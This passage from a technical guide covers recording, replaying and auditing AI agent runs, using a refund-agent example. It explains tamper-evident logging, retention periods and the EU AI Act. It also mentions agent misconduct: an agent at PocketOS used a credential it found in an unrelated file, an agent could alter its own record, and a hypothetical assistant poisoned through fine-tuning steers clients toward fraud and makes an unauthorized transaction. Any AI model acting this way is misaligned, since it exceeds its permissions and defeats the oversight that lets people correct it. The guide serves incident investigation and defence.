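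For replay, storing the model's responses is cheaper and more dependable than relying on deterministic inference. The stored text takes little space and stays the same whatever the provider does. Deterministic inference would, however, let investigators check that a recorded response came from the named model, which they can't do with stored text alone.

### Branching from a recorded step

An exact replay always ends the same way. To find out whether a different input would have changed the outcome, an investigator has to leave the record at a chosen step:

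1. Replay the run from the record up to step *k*.
2. Change one thing.
3. Let the model and the tools run live from there.
4. Repeat this many times and count the outcomes.
5. Do the same without the change, for comparison.

Shah describes five things to try at a step: let the model choose again with nothing changed, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier history, or switch to another model from that point on. For the refund, the obvious change to try is replacing "8420" with "8420 cents" at step 4.

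If 70 of 100 unchanged branches issue $8,420 and only 3 of 100 branches with the unit do, the missing unit made a difference. A single branch could not have shown this, because 30 of the unchanged branches avoided the error by chance. Using such counts to attribute a failure to a particular step is harder, because every later step varies too.

Replaying the steps before the branch takes almost no compute, because the log supplies the answers. In Nakajima's example, a developer who changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run has to run only the steps from 150 onward live. A branch of the refund run after step 4 needs eight live model calls, so 200 branches need 1,600.

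Restoring the recorded steps makes a failure easier to reproduce. In August 2026, Luan and colleagues reported a test of three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and human annotators marked the earliest point in each failed run where an error became visible and fixable. The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by replaying the record up to that point and continuing live, and three times by restarting the task.

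| | Replay, then live | Full rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that reproduced the same failure | 80.78% | 67.97% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 52.43% | 41.42% |

The advantage is modest partly because the replay often had little to restore. In the 71% of cases where it covered only two or three events, it beat the full rerun by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 26 points where it covered at least nine. A language model labeled pairs of failures as the same or different, and a manual check of 72 labels found five errors and three unclear cases.

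Nearly a fifth of the attempts failed to reproduce the original failure although nobody had changed anything, so an investigator needs the unchanged branches for comparison. The replayed part was exact every time, so the variation came from the live part and from errors in judging. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original run normally but rejected requests from the new one because it sent too many.

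### Keeping side effects out of a replay

Unlike a full replay, a branch runs tools live, so a careless test of the refund could pay the customer another hundred times. The team has to decide in advance what each tool will do during a branch.

| Tool in the refund run | What it does during a branch |
| --- | --- |
| Order lookup and returns policy | Returns the stored result if the request is unchanged, and otherwise reads a copy of that day's data |
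| Refund | Goes to a simulated payment service that notes the request and returns a realistic answer |
| Email | Goes to a mailbox that delivers nothing |
| Saving the note and closing the request | Changes a test database, which the harness resets before every branch |

Stored responses alone are not enough when a branch makes a request that the original run did not. If a branch requests a refund of $84.20, for example, the log has no response to return, so the team needs a simulated service that can respond to new requests.

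The opposite problem arises when a branch starts after a tool has changed something. Luan and colleagues point out that returning a stored success message does not recreate the original call's effects. Suppose a branch of the refund run starts at step 10. The replay has supplied the success message from step 9, but the test database contains no refund. An agent that checks the database might conclude that the refund failed and issue another. To avoid this, the harness can repeat the earlier changes in a freshly reset copy of the database, or the team can restore a snapshot from that point in the run. Neither is needed if no step in the branch depends on the earlier changes.

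The machine that runs the branches should have no production credentials and no network access beyond the model's provider. A gap in the simulation will then cause an error instead of a second refund. At PocketOS, the agent found a working token in an unrelated file, so leaving credentials out of the agent's instructions is not enough.

How closely a restored environment matches the original depends on what one compares. Liu and Lu examined this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 and executed the agents' recorded code, unchanged, in fresh copies of AppWorld. They ran each case twice under each of two methods of controlling random numbers, for a total of 284 attempts.

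| What had to match the original | Matches with the declared settings | Matches with the random number generator reset before each interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches in the strictest comparison were trivial. In 25 of the 29 cases that failed with the declared settings, the first difference was in text about when a login token would expire. Ignoring such text is reasonable when the recorded code runs regardless of what appears on the screen, but it is riskier in a branch, where a live model reads the text and may react to it.

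Two copies of an environment can also pass every check and still differ in ways that matter later. In one case, both methods reproduced the printed output, database changes and test result, and the two copies' final database rows matched, but their random number generators had reached different positions. When Liu and Lu then sent both copies the same password reset request, the copies stored different reset codes. Their login tokens also differed. In one copy, repeated logins had produced the same token each time, so logging out disabled a token that still worked in the other copy. These results come from one agent and one old version of AppWorld, and they don't show how common such differences are. Investigators should still report exactly what matched, such as "the same tool calls and the same database rows", because "a faithful replay" could describe any row of the table.

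### Turning an incident into a test

Replay can also test whether a fix works. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) introduced cut-point replay, in which some calls get their recorded responses while others run live with new code. One of its six sample incidents involves a refund tool that treats an order number as the amount to pay. The test sends the model's recorded request for the excessive refund to the revised tool, which rejects it if the new spending cap works. The shop could use the same method to test a $500 cap against the exact call that cost it $8,336, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the code.

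Recording added 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with a model call that takes a large fraction of a second. Twenty full replays of each incident showed no differences. To check whether the tests would detect a damaged safeguard, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the protective code, such as altering a comparison. The tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 made no difference to how the code handled the recorded input, and the other 31 changed only details such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that used recorded responses for every call caught none of the changes because they never ran the tool's code.

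Chawla and Koul used simulated models and runs of only three steps, and they wrote the incidents, safeguards and tests together. The perfect replays therefore show that Chronicle stores and retrieves responses correctly, but not how well it would work on a long run with a live provider. Developers also have to mark each call they want Chronicle to record. If they miss one, that call runs live during a replay without any warning.

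Each recording also tests only one input. A test built from the coat incident would confirm that a $500 cap stops a refund of $8,420, but it would not reveal that a customer who returns a $4 pair of socks can still receive $400.

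## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

A complete record is useful only if it still exists, unaltered, when someone needs it. Software may fail to write a record, a disk failure or clean-up job may destroy it, or a person, a program or the agent itself may alter it. Investigators found altered transcripts after the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Most research on agent logs concerns alteration, but missing records are harder to notice and probably more common.

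### Three months of missing events

OpenAI keeps an audit log for businesses that use its models through an API. It lists administrative events, such as someone creating an API key or adding a user. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. According to OpenAI (2026), one new service lacked a setting it needed to publish audit events, so the events it handled never reached the log. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. Customers reported the problem on February 19, 2026, which is how OpenAI found out. Engineers deployed a fix a little over two hours after opening the incident.

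OpenAI rebuilt what it could of the missing records from other databases, but for 18 types of event it permanently lost the field identifying who had acted, including the user and IP address. For six of those types, it could reconstruct only the latest update to each item. A customer investigating a suspicious key from January might learn that the key existed but not who created it.

No attacker was involved, and cryptography would not have helped, because the events that did arrive were genuine. A recorder needs its own alarms, and each kind misses something:

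- *Sequence numbers.* The recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 5,511 to 5,513 reveals a missing one. If the recorder stops completely, there is no jump to see.
- *Heartbeats.* The recorder sends a short entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, with the last number it used. A missed heartbeat sets off an alarm. OpenAI's new service might never have sent a first heartbeat, so the alarm has to work from a list of services that ought to be reporting.
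- *Volume alerts.* OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event. These work best for common events. An event that happens three times a day on average will be absent on about one day in 20 by chance, so an alert for a day's silence would often be false.
- *Test events.* A scheduled job performs a harmless action every hour, such as creating and deleting a dummy key, and checks that both events reach the log. This tests the whole path, but only for the services and event types the job covers.

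A test event on each new service would probably have exposed OpenAI's mistake within an hour. The shop in the refund example could run a similar test by refunding one cent to its own account.

### Where the recorder should sit

In most deployments the harness writes the only record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. It also found that the coding harness SWE-agent lost records in normal use. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, and nothing in them showed a gap.

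Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they had placed a second recorder outside the harness. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. They compared the two records to find events the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the outside record, and entries that were false or altered, which appeared only in the harness's record.

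To test this, they made 84 further runs under rules they had fixed in advance and altered copies of 66 of the resulting records. The comparison caught 64 alterations. It found no invented content in the 84 originals, and the omissions it reported were real omissions by SWE-agent. Language models that had only the harness's record did much worse. In an earlier set of records, the model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The comparison needs tuning for each record format. On another set, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 originals until the researchers exempted more kinds of harmless difference.

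The shop could send the agent's model calls and tool calls through a gateway, a separate program that records each call before passing it on. The agent should not be able to stop or configure the gateway, and neither the agent nor the harness should hold a credential for the storage where the gateway writes. That storage should belong to a separate cloud account, because otherwise an agent that finds an administrator's credential could reach it. In the 84-run test, the harness could reach the network only through the recorder and had no permission to write to the outside record.

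A gateway misses actions that don't pass through it, so the shop should also compare its traces with records held by the systems the agent acts on. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends doing this routinely and in both directions. A refund in the payment service with no matching trace means something acted without leaving a trace, while a trace with no matching refund means the call failed or the trace is wrong. The agent also needs its own credential for this to work. In the paper's example of an email missing from the agent's log, an auditor can't tell who sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

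The system that grants permission should also record each approval, including the order number and the amount, independently of the agent. If the only record that a manager clicked "confirm" is in the agent's own chat window, the shop has no independent evidence of what the manager approved, and an approval for $84.20 could pass as an approval for $8,420.

Model providers can sometimes supply another independent record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and every one matched their own record byte for byte. A match confirms what the model received and wrote, but not what the tools did.

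### Hash chains and signatures

Separate storage makes a record harder to change, and a tamper-evident log makes changes detectable. The simplest version is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash computed from the entry itself and the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

Here *e_i* is the entry, *H* is the hash function and `||` joins two pieces of data. If someone changes the amount at step 9 of the refund run from 8420.00 to 84.20, the stored *h_9* no longer matches the entry. If they replace *h_9* as well, *h_10* no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But a computer can recalculate the whole chain almost instantly, so anyone who can rewrite the entire log can make it consistent again.

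A digital signature on each hash helps, because only someone with the private key can produce it. But the key is often on the same machine as the log, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets both. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to limit the damage. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with a hash of it and erases the original. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can recompute all the others. An intruder who takes over after entry 9 finds only the key for entry 10. Because a hash can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys and so can't forge entries 1 to 9.

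Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder controls everything the machine writes after the takeover. They also noted that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires write-once storage, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Cloud providers now offer storage that refuses deletions until a set date. Schneier and Kelsey added that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one can simply send each entry there immediately. Most agent deployments have such a connection, so their method matters most for agents on devices that are often offline.

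A designer can also give the latest hash to someone outside the company. If the shop emails it to its accountant every night, nobody can change an earlier entry without creating a mismatch with the accountant's copy. Entries written since the last email can still be changed without detection, so sending the hash every hour reduces that window from a day to an hour.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the latest hash in a chain requires the hashes or contents of all the later entries. For an entry halfway through a log of 1,048,576, that means more than 500,000 items, or about 17 MB if each is a 32-byte hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof far smaller. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash remains, called the root. With four entries it looks like this:

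```
a = H(H(e1) || H(e2))
b = H(H(e3) || H(e4))
root = H(a || b)
```

To prove that *e3* is in the log, the shop supplies *e3*, the hash of *e4*, and *a*. An investigator computes *b*, then the root, and compares that root with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A log of that size would cover nearly nine days, since the shop's agent takes about 120,000 steps a day. The shop could also prove to an outsider that one customer's entry is in the log without handing over the text of any other customer's entry.

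Logs grow, so an investigator also needs to know that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree that can prove this efficiently. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that one event was present, compared with up to 800 MB for a hash chain. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the shop produces between one and two. The same kind of tree underlies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that, according to *Right to History* (2026), protects billions of website certificates.

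This only works if someone checks. Crosby and Wallach assume that auditors regularly collect published roots and demand proofs. If the shop's accountant deletes the nightly emails unread, or nobody compares them with the log, an alteration will go unnoticed.

### What an intact log does not prove

An intact log can still be false or incomplete. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it over the falsified record.

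*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof that signatures and outside copies can't reveal an action missing from the log. Suppose a day at the shop could have gone two ways. In one, a manager approved every large refund. In the other, the agent also made a large refund that nobody approved and that was never logged. The log, its signatures and the accountant's copy of the hash are identical in both cases, so checking them can't show which one happened. Only an independent record that would have included the extra refund, such as the payment service's, can show that.

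A claim such as "a manager approves every refund over $500" is therefore much easier to disprove than to support. If the approval log is complete, one authenticated refund over $500 without an approval disproves the claim, whereas supporting it requires evidence covering every refund.

### Two recorders built for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these techniques. It stores each action as an event with eight parts: the call the model proposed, the guardrails that checked it, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the chain of thought, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it, so the record would be of only limited help in establishing why an agent acted. The recorder links events in a hash chain, groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree, and publishes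 a hash derived from each tree's root on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring.

In tests on simulated workloads, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a group, which is still short compared with a model call.

The researchers also tampered with the log at ten positions and checked which layers detected it:

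| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. These results follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

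The search results are more useful to a designer. The researchers planted failures in simulated logs and then searched for them. When they looked for the guardrail that had checked a destructive action, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured events returned only the correct one. For a question about delegation, the plain search returned 13 matches, again only one correct. The improvement came from giving each fact its own field, since a version with those fields but no cryptography did just as well. However, the test favored the recorder, because the researchers knew what they had planted, wrote the queries themselves, and compared their recorder with a plain text search instead of a mature logging product.

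Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes an open-source recorder that saves each run as a folder of files, which its user can then seal with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. It adds a fixed cost averaging 4.56 seconds per capture and about half a millisecond per intercepted call. The report contains no new experiments, but it is unusually frank about the system's limits:

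- Sealing is optional. In an unsealed folder, nothing checks the stored hashes.
- A valid signature shows that someone had the key, not who they were.
- Anyone can create a timestamp, so it is only a claim unless it traces back to an authority that the person checking it trusts.
- The proof stored with a run shows only that its log information is self-consistent, because nobody outside has signed or witnessed the root.
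- The agent's program can write to the folder that holds its own record. NovaFabric therefore treats the folder as untrusted once the program ends, and marks the run as failing verification if it finds certain signs of interference.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili sums up several of these points as "Intact is not trusted." The agent's access to the folder is the most serious limit, and a separate gateway would largely avoid it. One feature worth copying is a file that lists events NovaFabric dropped or failed to record, so an investigator can see some of the gaps.

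### Blockchain or a simpler witness

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues for a blockchain when two companies are in dispute and have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. There are simpler choices:

| Who holds the hash | What a checker relies on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accountant, auditor or insurer | That person's honesty and record-keeping | The other side may not accept them as neutral |
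| A timestamping service | The service's signature | The company could timestamp two histories and show only one |
| A public transparency log | The log's operator and the people who monitor it | Both sides have to accept the log |
| A public blockchain | The chain staying available | A checker still has to know which account belongs to the company |

Cost is no longer a strong argument against blockchains. The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the lower rate, the shop could publish one hash an hour for about $20 a year.

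A blockchain probably adds little for most companies, because it holds only hashes and the company still has to preserve the events themselves. The researchers did not test a simpler alternative, and they accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They also say that a timestamping service or transparency log may be better where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes blockchain anchoring, accepts that such services may offer similar properties to users willing to trust different parties.

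The shop should send its hashes to its accountant, or to locked storage that someone else controls, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests for its own log of agents' permissions. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from companies with no prior relationship deal with each other directly.

### When recording fails

A designer also has to decide whether the agent may keep working when the recorder fails. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets actions continue if the blockchain is unavailable. NovaFabric also keeps the agent running by default and notes the gap. A mode that would abort a run it can't seal is only planned. NovaFabric's component for collecting records from many machines is stricter and does not forward a batch it can't sign.

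Suppose the shop's recorder fails for an hour. At 10,000 runs a day, stopping the agent for that hour delays about 417 refunds, while letting it continue leaves about 417 runs unrecorded. If one run in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, the chance that one of those 417 does is about 0.4%, which seems to favor continuing.

But that figure is valid only if recording failures and agent failures are unrelated. A full disk, a faulty update or an intrusion can cause both. If the agent may act without a recorder, anyone who can disable the recorder can also act unobserved. But if the agent always stops when the recorder is off, the same person can shut down the shop's refunds.

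Blocking actions that cannot be logged also makes a logging failure obvious. If OpenAI had done this for administrative changes, someone would probably have noticed the failure in November instead of February. But the unlogged changes included deleting API keys, so the block would also have prevented customers from revoking a stolen key. Any rule that blocks unlogged actions needs an exception for actions that limit damage.

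The shop should therefore decide, action by action, what the agent may do while the recorder is down. The agent can keep looking up orders and drafting notes, with its steps saved locally until the recorder returns. Refunds should wait, since customers can usually tolerate an hour's delay. In normal operation, the gateway should record each intended refund and wait for storage to confirm the write before calling the payment service, then record the result. The wait adds perhaps a few milliseconds. If the gateway crashes partway through, an investigator will find an intended refund with no result and can check with the payment service whether the money went out.

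## How long to keep records and who may read them

Write-once storage and hash chains stop a record from disappearing too early, but the shop also has to decide when to delete it. The reason to delete traces is their contents rather than the cost of storage, which is only about $12 a month for a year of refund traces.

### Working out a retention period

A record has to outlast the delay between an incident and its discovery. The FAA raised the required length of cockpit voice recordings from two hours to 25 for this reason, but for agents the delay can be weeks or months.

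Suppose half of the shop's incidents surface within 10 days, and an undiscovered incident is equally likely to surface on any given day, however old it is. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, so half of the remaining incidents surface in every further 10 days. If the shop keeps records for *T* days and the median delay is *m* days, the share of incidents that surface while the record still exists is:

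`share = 1 − 2^(−T/m)`

If the number of unnoticed incidents halves every 10 days, keeping records for 30 days covers 87.5% of incidents, and keeping them for 60 days covers about 98%. The shop should add a week or so to whatever period it picks, because someone who notices an incident on the last day needs time to stop the deletion.

The assumption of a constant daily chance of discovery fails for slow harms. If an agent writes a security flaw into a program, the flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it a year later. If it underpays refunds by a few cents, the error may be found only at the annual audit. Suppose one incident in five is like this, with a median delay of 180 days before discovery, and the rest still have a median of 10 days.

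| Records kept for | Share covered if all incidents surface quickly | Share covered if one in five is slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 87.5% | 72% |
| 60 days | 98% | 83% |
| 180 days | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 365 days | Over 99.9% | 95% |

At one serious failure in 100,000 runs, the shop has about 36 a year. If it keeps records for 60 days, it would lose the trace of fewer than one a year in the first case and about six in the second. The shop wouldn't notice this from the overall median, because the slow incidents only raise it from 10 days to about 14.

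Past incidents also tend to understate the delay. A three-month-old deployment can't have had a six-month delay, and a team that deletes records after 30 days will struggle to confirm older incidents. The shop should therefore assume longer delays than its own history suggests. OpenAI's business customers, who had a reason to look, took about three months to report the gap in its audit log.

### What the law requires

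The logging duties in the EU AI Act (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include AI used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk under the Act.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the companies that use the systems. Financial institutions in either role keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires of them.

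None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses like those above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies change an agent's model and instructions so often that many agents would probably lose the exemption quickly.

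The EU AI Act does not require anyone to keep a model's full context. Its *Article 12* covers events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring during use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is weaker than Dehghantanha and Homayoun's description of it as requiring enough traceability to reconstruct how a system functioned. A log of actions that omits the model's context could arguably comply.

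Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died and two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause.

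Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so Article 73 probably binds almost nobody for now. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version had still not been published in July 2026.

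Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties, which are already in force. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that these duties covered the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but may not cover future ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the code of practice for such developers. It called for the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable", so a developer that kept fewer records would have less to report.

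In the United States, the closest rules cover particular sectors and predate agents. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. The rule would cover an email that a broker's AI agent sent to a client, but probably not the context that led the agent to write it. HIPAA's health privacy rules require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but they don't specify anything about a model's inputs.

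Data protection law limits how long a company may keep records, and it overrides the EU's six-month minimums where the two conflict. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed period but lets a company keep identifiable data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. "In case something goes wrong" is a weak justification for keeping every customer's messages for years. A measured discovery delay is a much better justification for a retention period, so the calculation above also helps with compliance.

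### What a trace exposes

The shop's payment system, mailbox and customer database each have their own access controls. A trace copies parts of all three into one place, so anyone who can read the trace store can see that data without going through those controls. Traces can also contain working credentials. At PocketOS, the agent read a token from a file, so a full trace of that run would probably have included the token. Even if a trace contained no personal data or credentials, a thief could learn from it which checks the refund agent applies and how to word a request that passes them.

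Keeping records longer exposes more customer data, whereas a $500 refund cap exposes none. At 10,000 runs a day, a 60-day store holds 600,000 runs and a one-year store holds 3.65 million. If one incident in five is slow, the one-year store would preserve the traces of four or five more serious failures a year, but a thief could steal six times as many customer records. Keeping records for 180 days would preserve the traces of two or three more failures than 60 days, with three times the exposure. That seems a reasonable default for the shop, but an agent that handled medical records would need a stronger case for it.

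Courts can also demand traces. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. It later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A company that keeps full traces may have to search and review them and give them to an opponent, although the traces might also clear it.

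US courts generally accept routine deletion until a company should expect a lawsuit. From then on, the company has to preserve relevant records and risks sanctions if it doesn't. The shop should therefore write down its deletion schedule in advance and follow it. Shortening the schedule after an incident would look like destroying evidence. Anyone on the finance team should be able to place a hold on deletion as soon as something looks wrong. The hold should cover the suspect run and other runs that used the same versions of the model and tools, so that an investigator can compare them.

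Ezell and colleagues note that companies are unsure what liability they take on by documenting incidents, which discourages them from doing it.

### Zero data retention

Model providers keep their own copies of what customers send. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic stored its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. If the delays in the table above are right, between 12.5% and 28% of the shop's incidents would surface after the provider had deleted a 30-day copy.

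OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. For a law firm or a hospital, this removes one place where confidential data could leak. OpenAI said the 2025 court order did not affect API customers with such agreements, because OpenAI held no copies of their data.

A customer can still reconstruct an incident when the provider retains nothing, because it can record everything that passes through its own gateway. But zero retention removes an independent copy that an investigator could use to check the customer's records, as Dai and colleagues did. If the provider returns only a summary of the chain of thought, as some do, the full text is presumably lost too.

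Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under these contracts. They suggest restricting who can have them, which they argue could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. The argument is strongest when the customer is the wrongdoer, because someone using an agent for fraud won't keep honest records and the provider's copy may be the only evidence. If the customer is an honest hospital, refusing zero retention would add a privacy risk, and the provider's records would mostly duplicate the hospital's own. A provider could instead grant zero retention on condition that the customer keeps full traces for an agreed period and shows that it can retrieve them. Ezell and colleagues don't propose this. A dishonest customer could still lie about its records, so the provider would also have to vet applicants.

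They also recommend keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. The refund agent's records would therefore be kept longer than those of an agent that only answered questions about opening hours.

### Keeping less, or locking it away

A company can limit the exposure in several ways, and most of them cost an investigator something.

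| Remedy | How it works | What an investigator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redaction when recording | The harness masks sensitive text before saving it | The masked text, permanently |
| Deletable keys | The recorder encrypts each run with its own key, and deleting the key makes the run unreadable | The whole run, once someone deletes the key |
| Tiered retention | Full text expires first, and a shorter record lasts longer | The context of incidents discovered late |
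| Sealed storage | Nobody can read the full text until an incident justifies opening it | Nothing, if the keys survive |

The shop should always redact passwords and tokens. Redacting customers' messages is riskier, because if a customer hid an instruction in the refund request, removing the message would remove the evidence of it. Redaction can also break replay, since a context rebuilt from masked text won't match the saved hash.

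The harness can keep names and addresses out of the saved context by replacing them with placeholders before the model sees the text and restoring the real values when the model calls a tool. The saved context is then still exactly what the model read. This doesn't work for details the agent has to reason about, such as a customer's description of an illness.

Write-once storage prevents deletion, but the shop may have to delete a customer's data on request. It can destroy the data's encryption key instead, and the hash chain will still verify if it covers the encrypted text. An investigator could then see that a record had existed, and when, but could not read it. But anyone who can delete a key can destroy evidence instantly. A customer who had hidden an instruction could request deletion before the finance team noticed the loss. The shop should check for a hold before each deletion, require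 two people to approve it, and log it outside the trace store. The GDPR allows a company to refuse a deletion request while it needs the data for a legal claim.

With tiered retention, the shop might keep full text for 180 days, then only the tool calls, their results, the version numbers and the hashes for two years. If someone noticed the $8,420 refund in month eight, an investigator could still find the "8420" recorded without a unit, but could no longer check whether the customer's message contained an instruction.

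Sealed storage preserves the most evidence. The shop could split the key among its owner, its lawyer and its accountant so that any two of them can open a run. Data protection law still applies to sealed data, and a court can order the shop to open it. Sealing also makes routine work such as nightly replays harder, but the shop can run these automatically inside the sealed store and release only whether each one matched. The shop should open the seal during its staged incident, because otherwise it might not discover a lost key until it needs the evidence.

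These remedies work well together. The shop could mask credentials, replace names with placeholders, encrypt each run with its own key and keep the full text sealed for 180 days. Its engineers would normally see only tool names, times and errors. An investigator would open one run at a time under a case number, and the record store would log every read. The agent should have no read access, because someone who hijacked it could then extract other customers' messages.

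A coding agent's trace also includes everything a programmer typed to it, so programmers have the same reason as pilots to fear that their employer will use the record against them. A rule against using traces for routine performance reviews would help, provided the company adopts it before the first incident.

### What each party can conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by what they can access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers the deployment's prompts, logs and tool calls, and the documents the agent searched. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and outward behavior.

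In an invented example, a financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which spends several weeks steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction.

| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider (white box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
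| Advisory firm (grey box) | Prompts, document store, tool calls, logs of policy checks | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator (black box) | Reported outputs and whatever the firm provides | The harmful behavior is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs | Low |

The regulator also learns that the provider has updated the model since the incident, so it can't examine the version that caused the harm. It has to test a surrogate model built to imitate the original.

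Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these confidence levels for illustration rather than measuring them. They also warn that methods for tracing behavior back to training data are approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, so "high" may overstate the confidence those methods allow. Confidence depends on the question as well as on access. In the refund example, the shop can be nearly certain from its own trace that the lookup tool returned no unit. The provider may have the weights but can't see the shop's payment system, so it can't confirm that any money moved. It could still test whether the model tends to read bare numbers as dollars and look for a cause in its training. The customer sees only an email and a larger credit than expected.

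A full account therefore usually needs evidence from several parties whose interests differ. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some findings about their own systems. They suggest that after severe incidents developers should give investigators secure access to the same model version in the same environment, on site or through a special interface. They also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to use such access, and that a confidential analysis does little for public accountability unless part of it is published. Even METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, faced limits on what it could see.

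### What to agree in advance

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that no standard procedure exists for getting evidence from a provider, so an investigator without a contract depends on goodwill. A company deploying an agent should try to secure these terms before launch:

- *Version.* The provider names the exact model version in every response, announces changes and keeps retired versions available to investigators for an agreed period.
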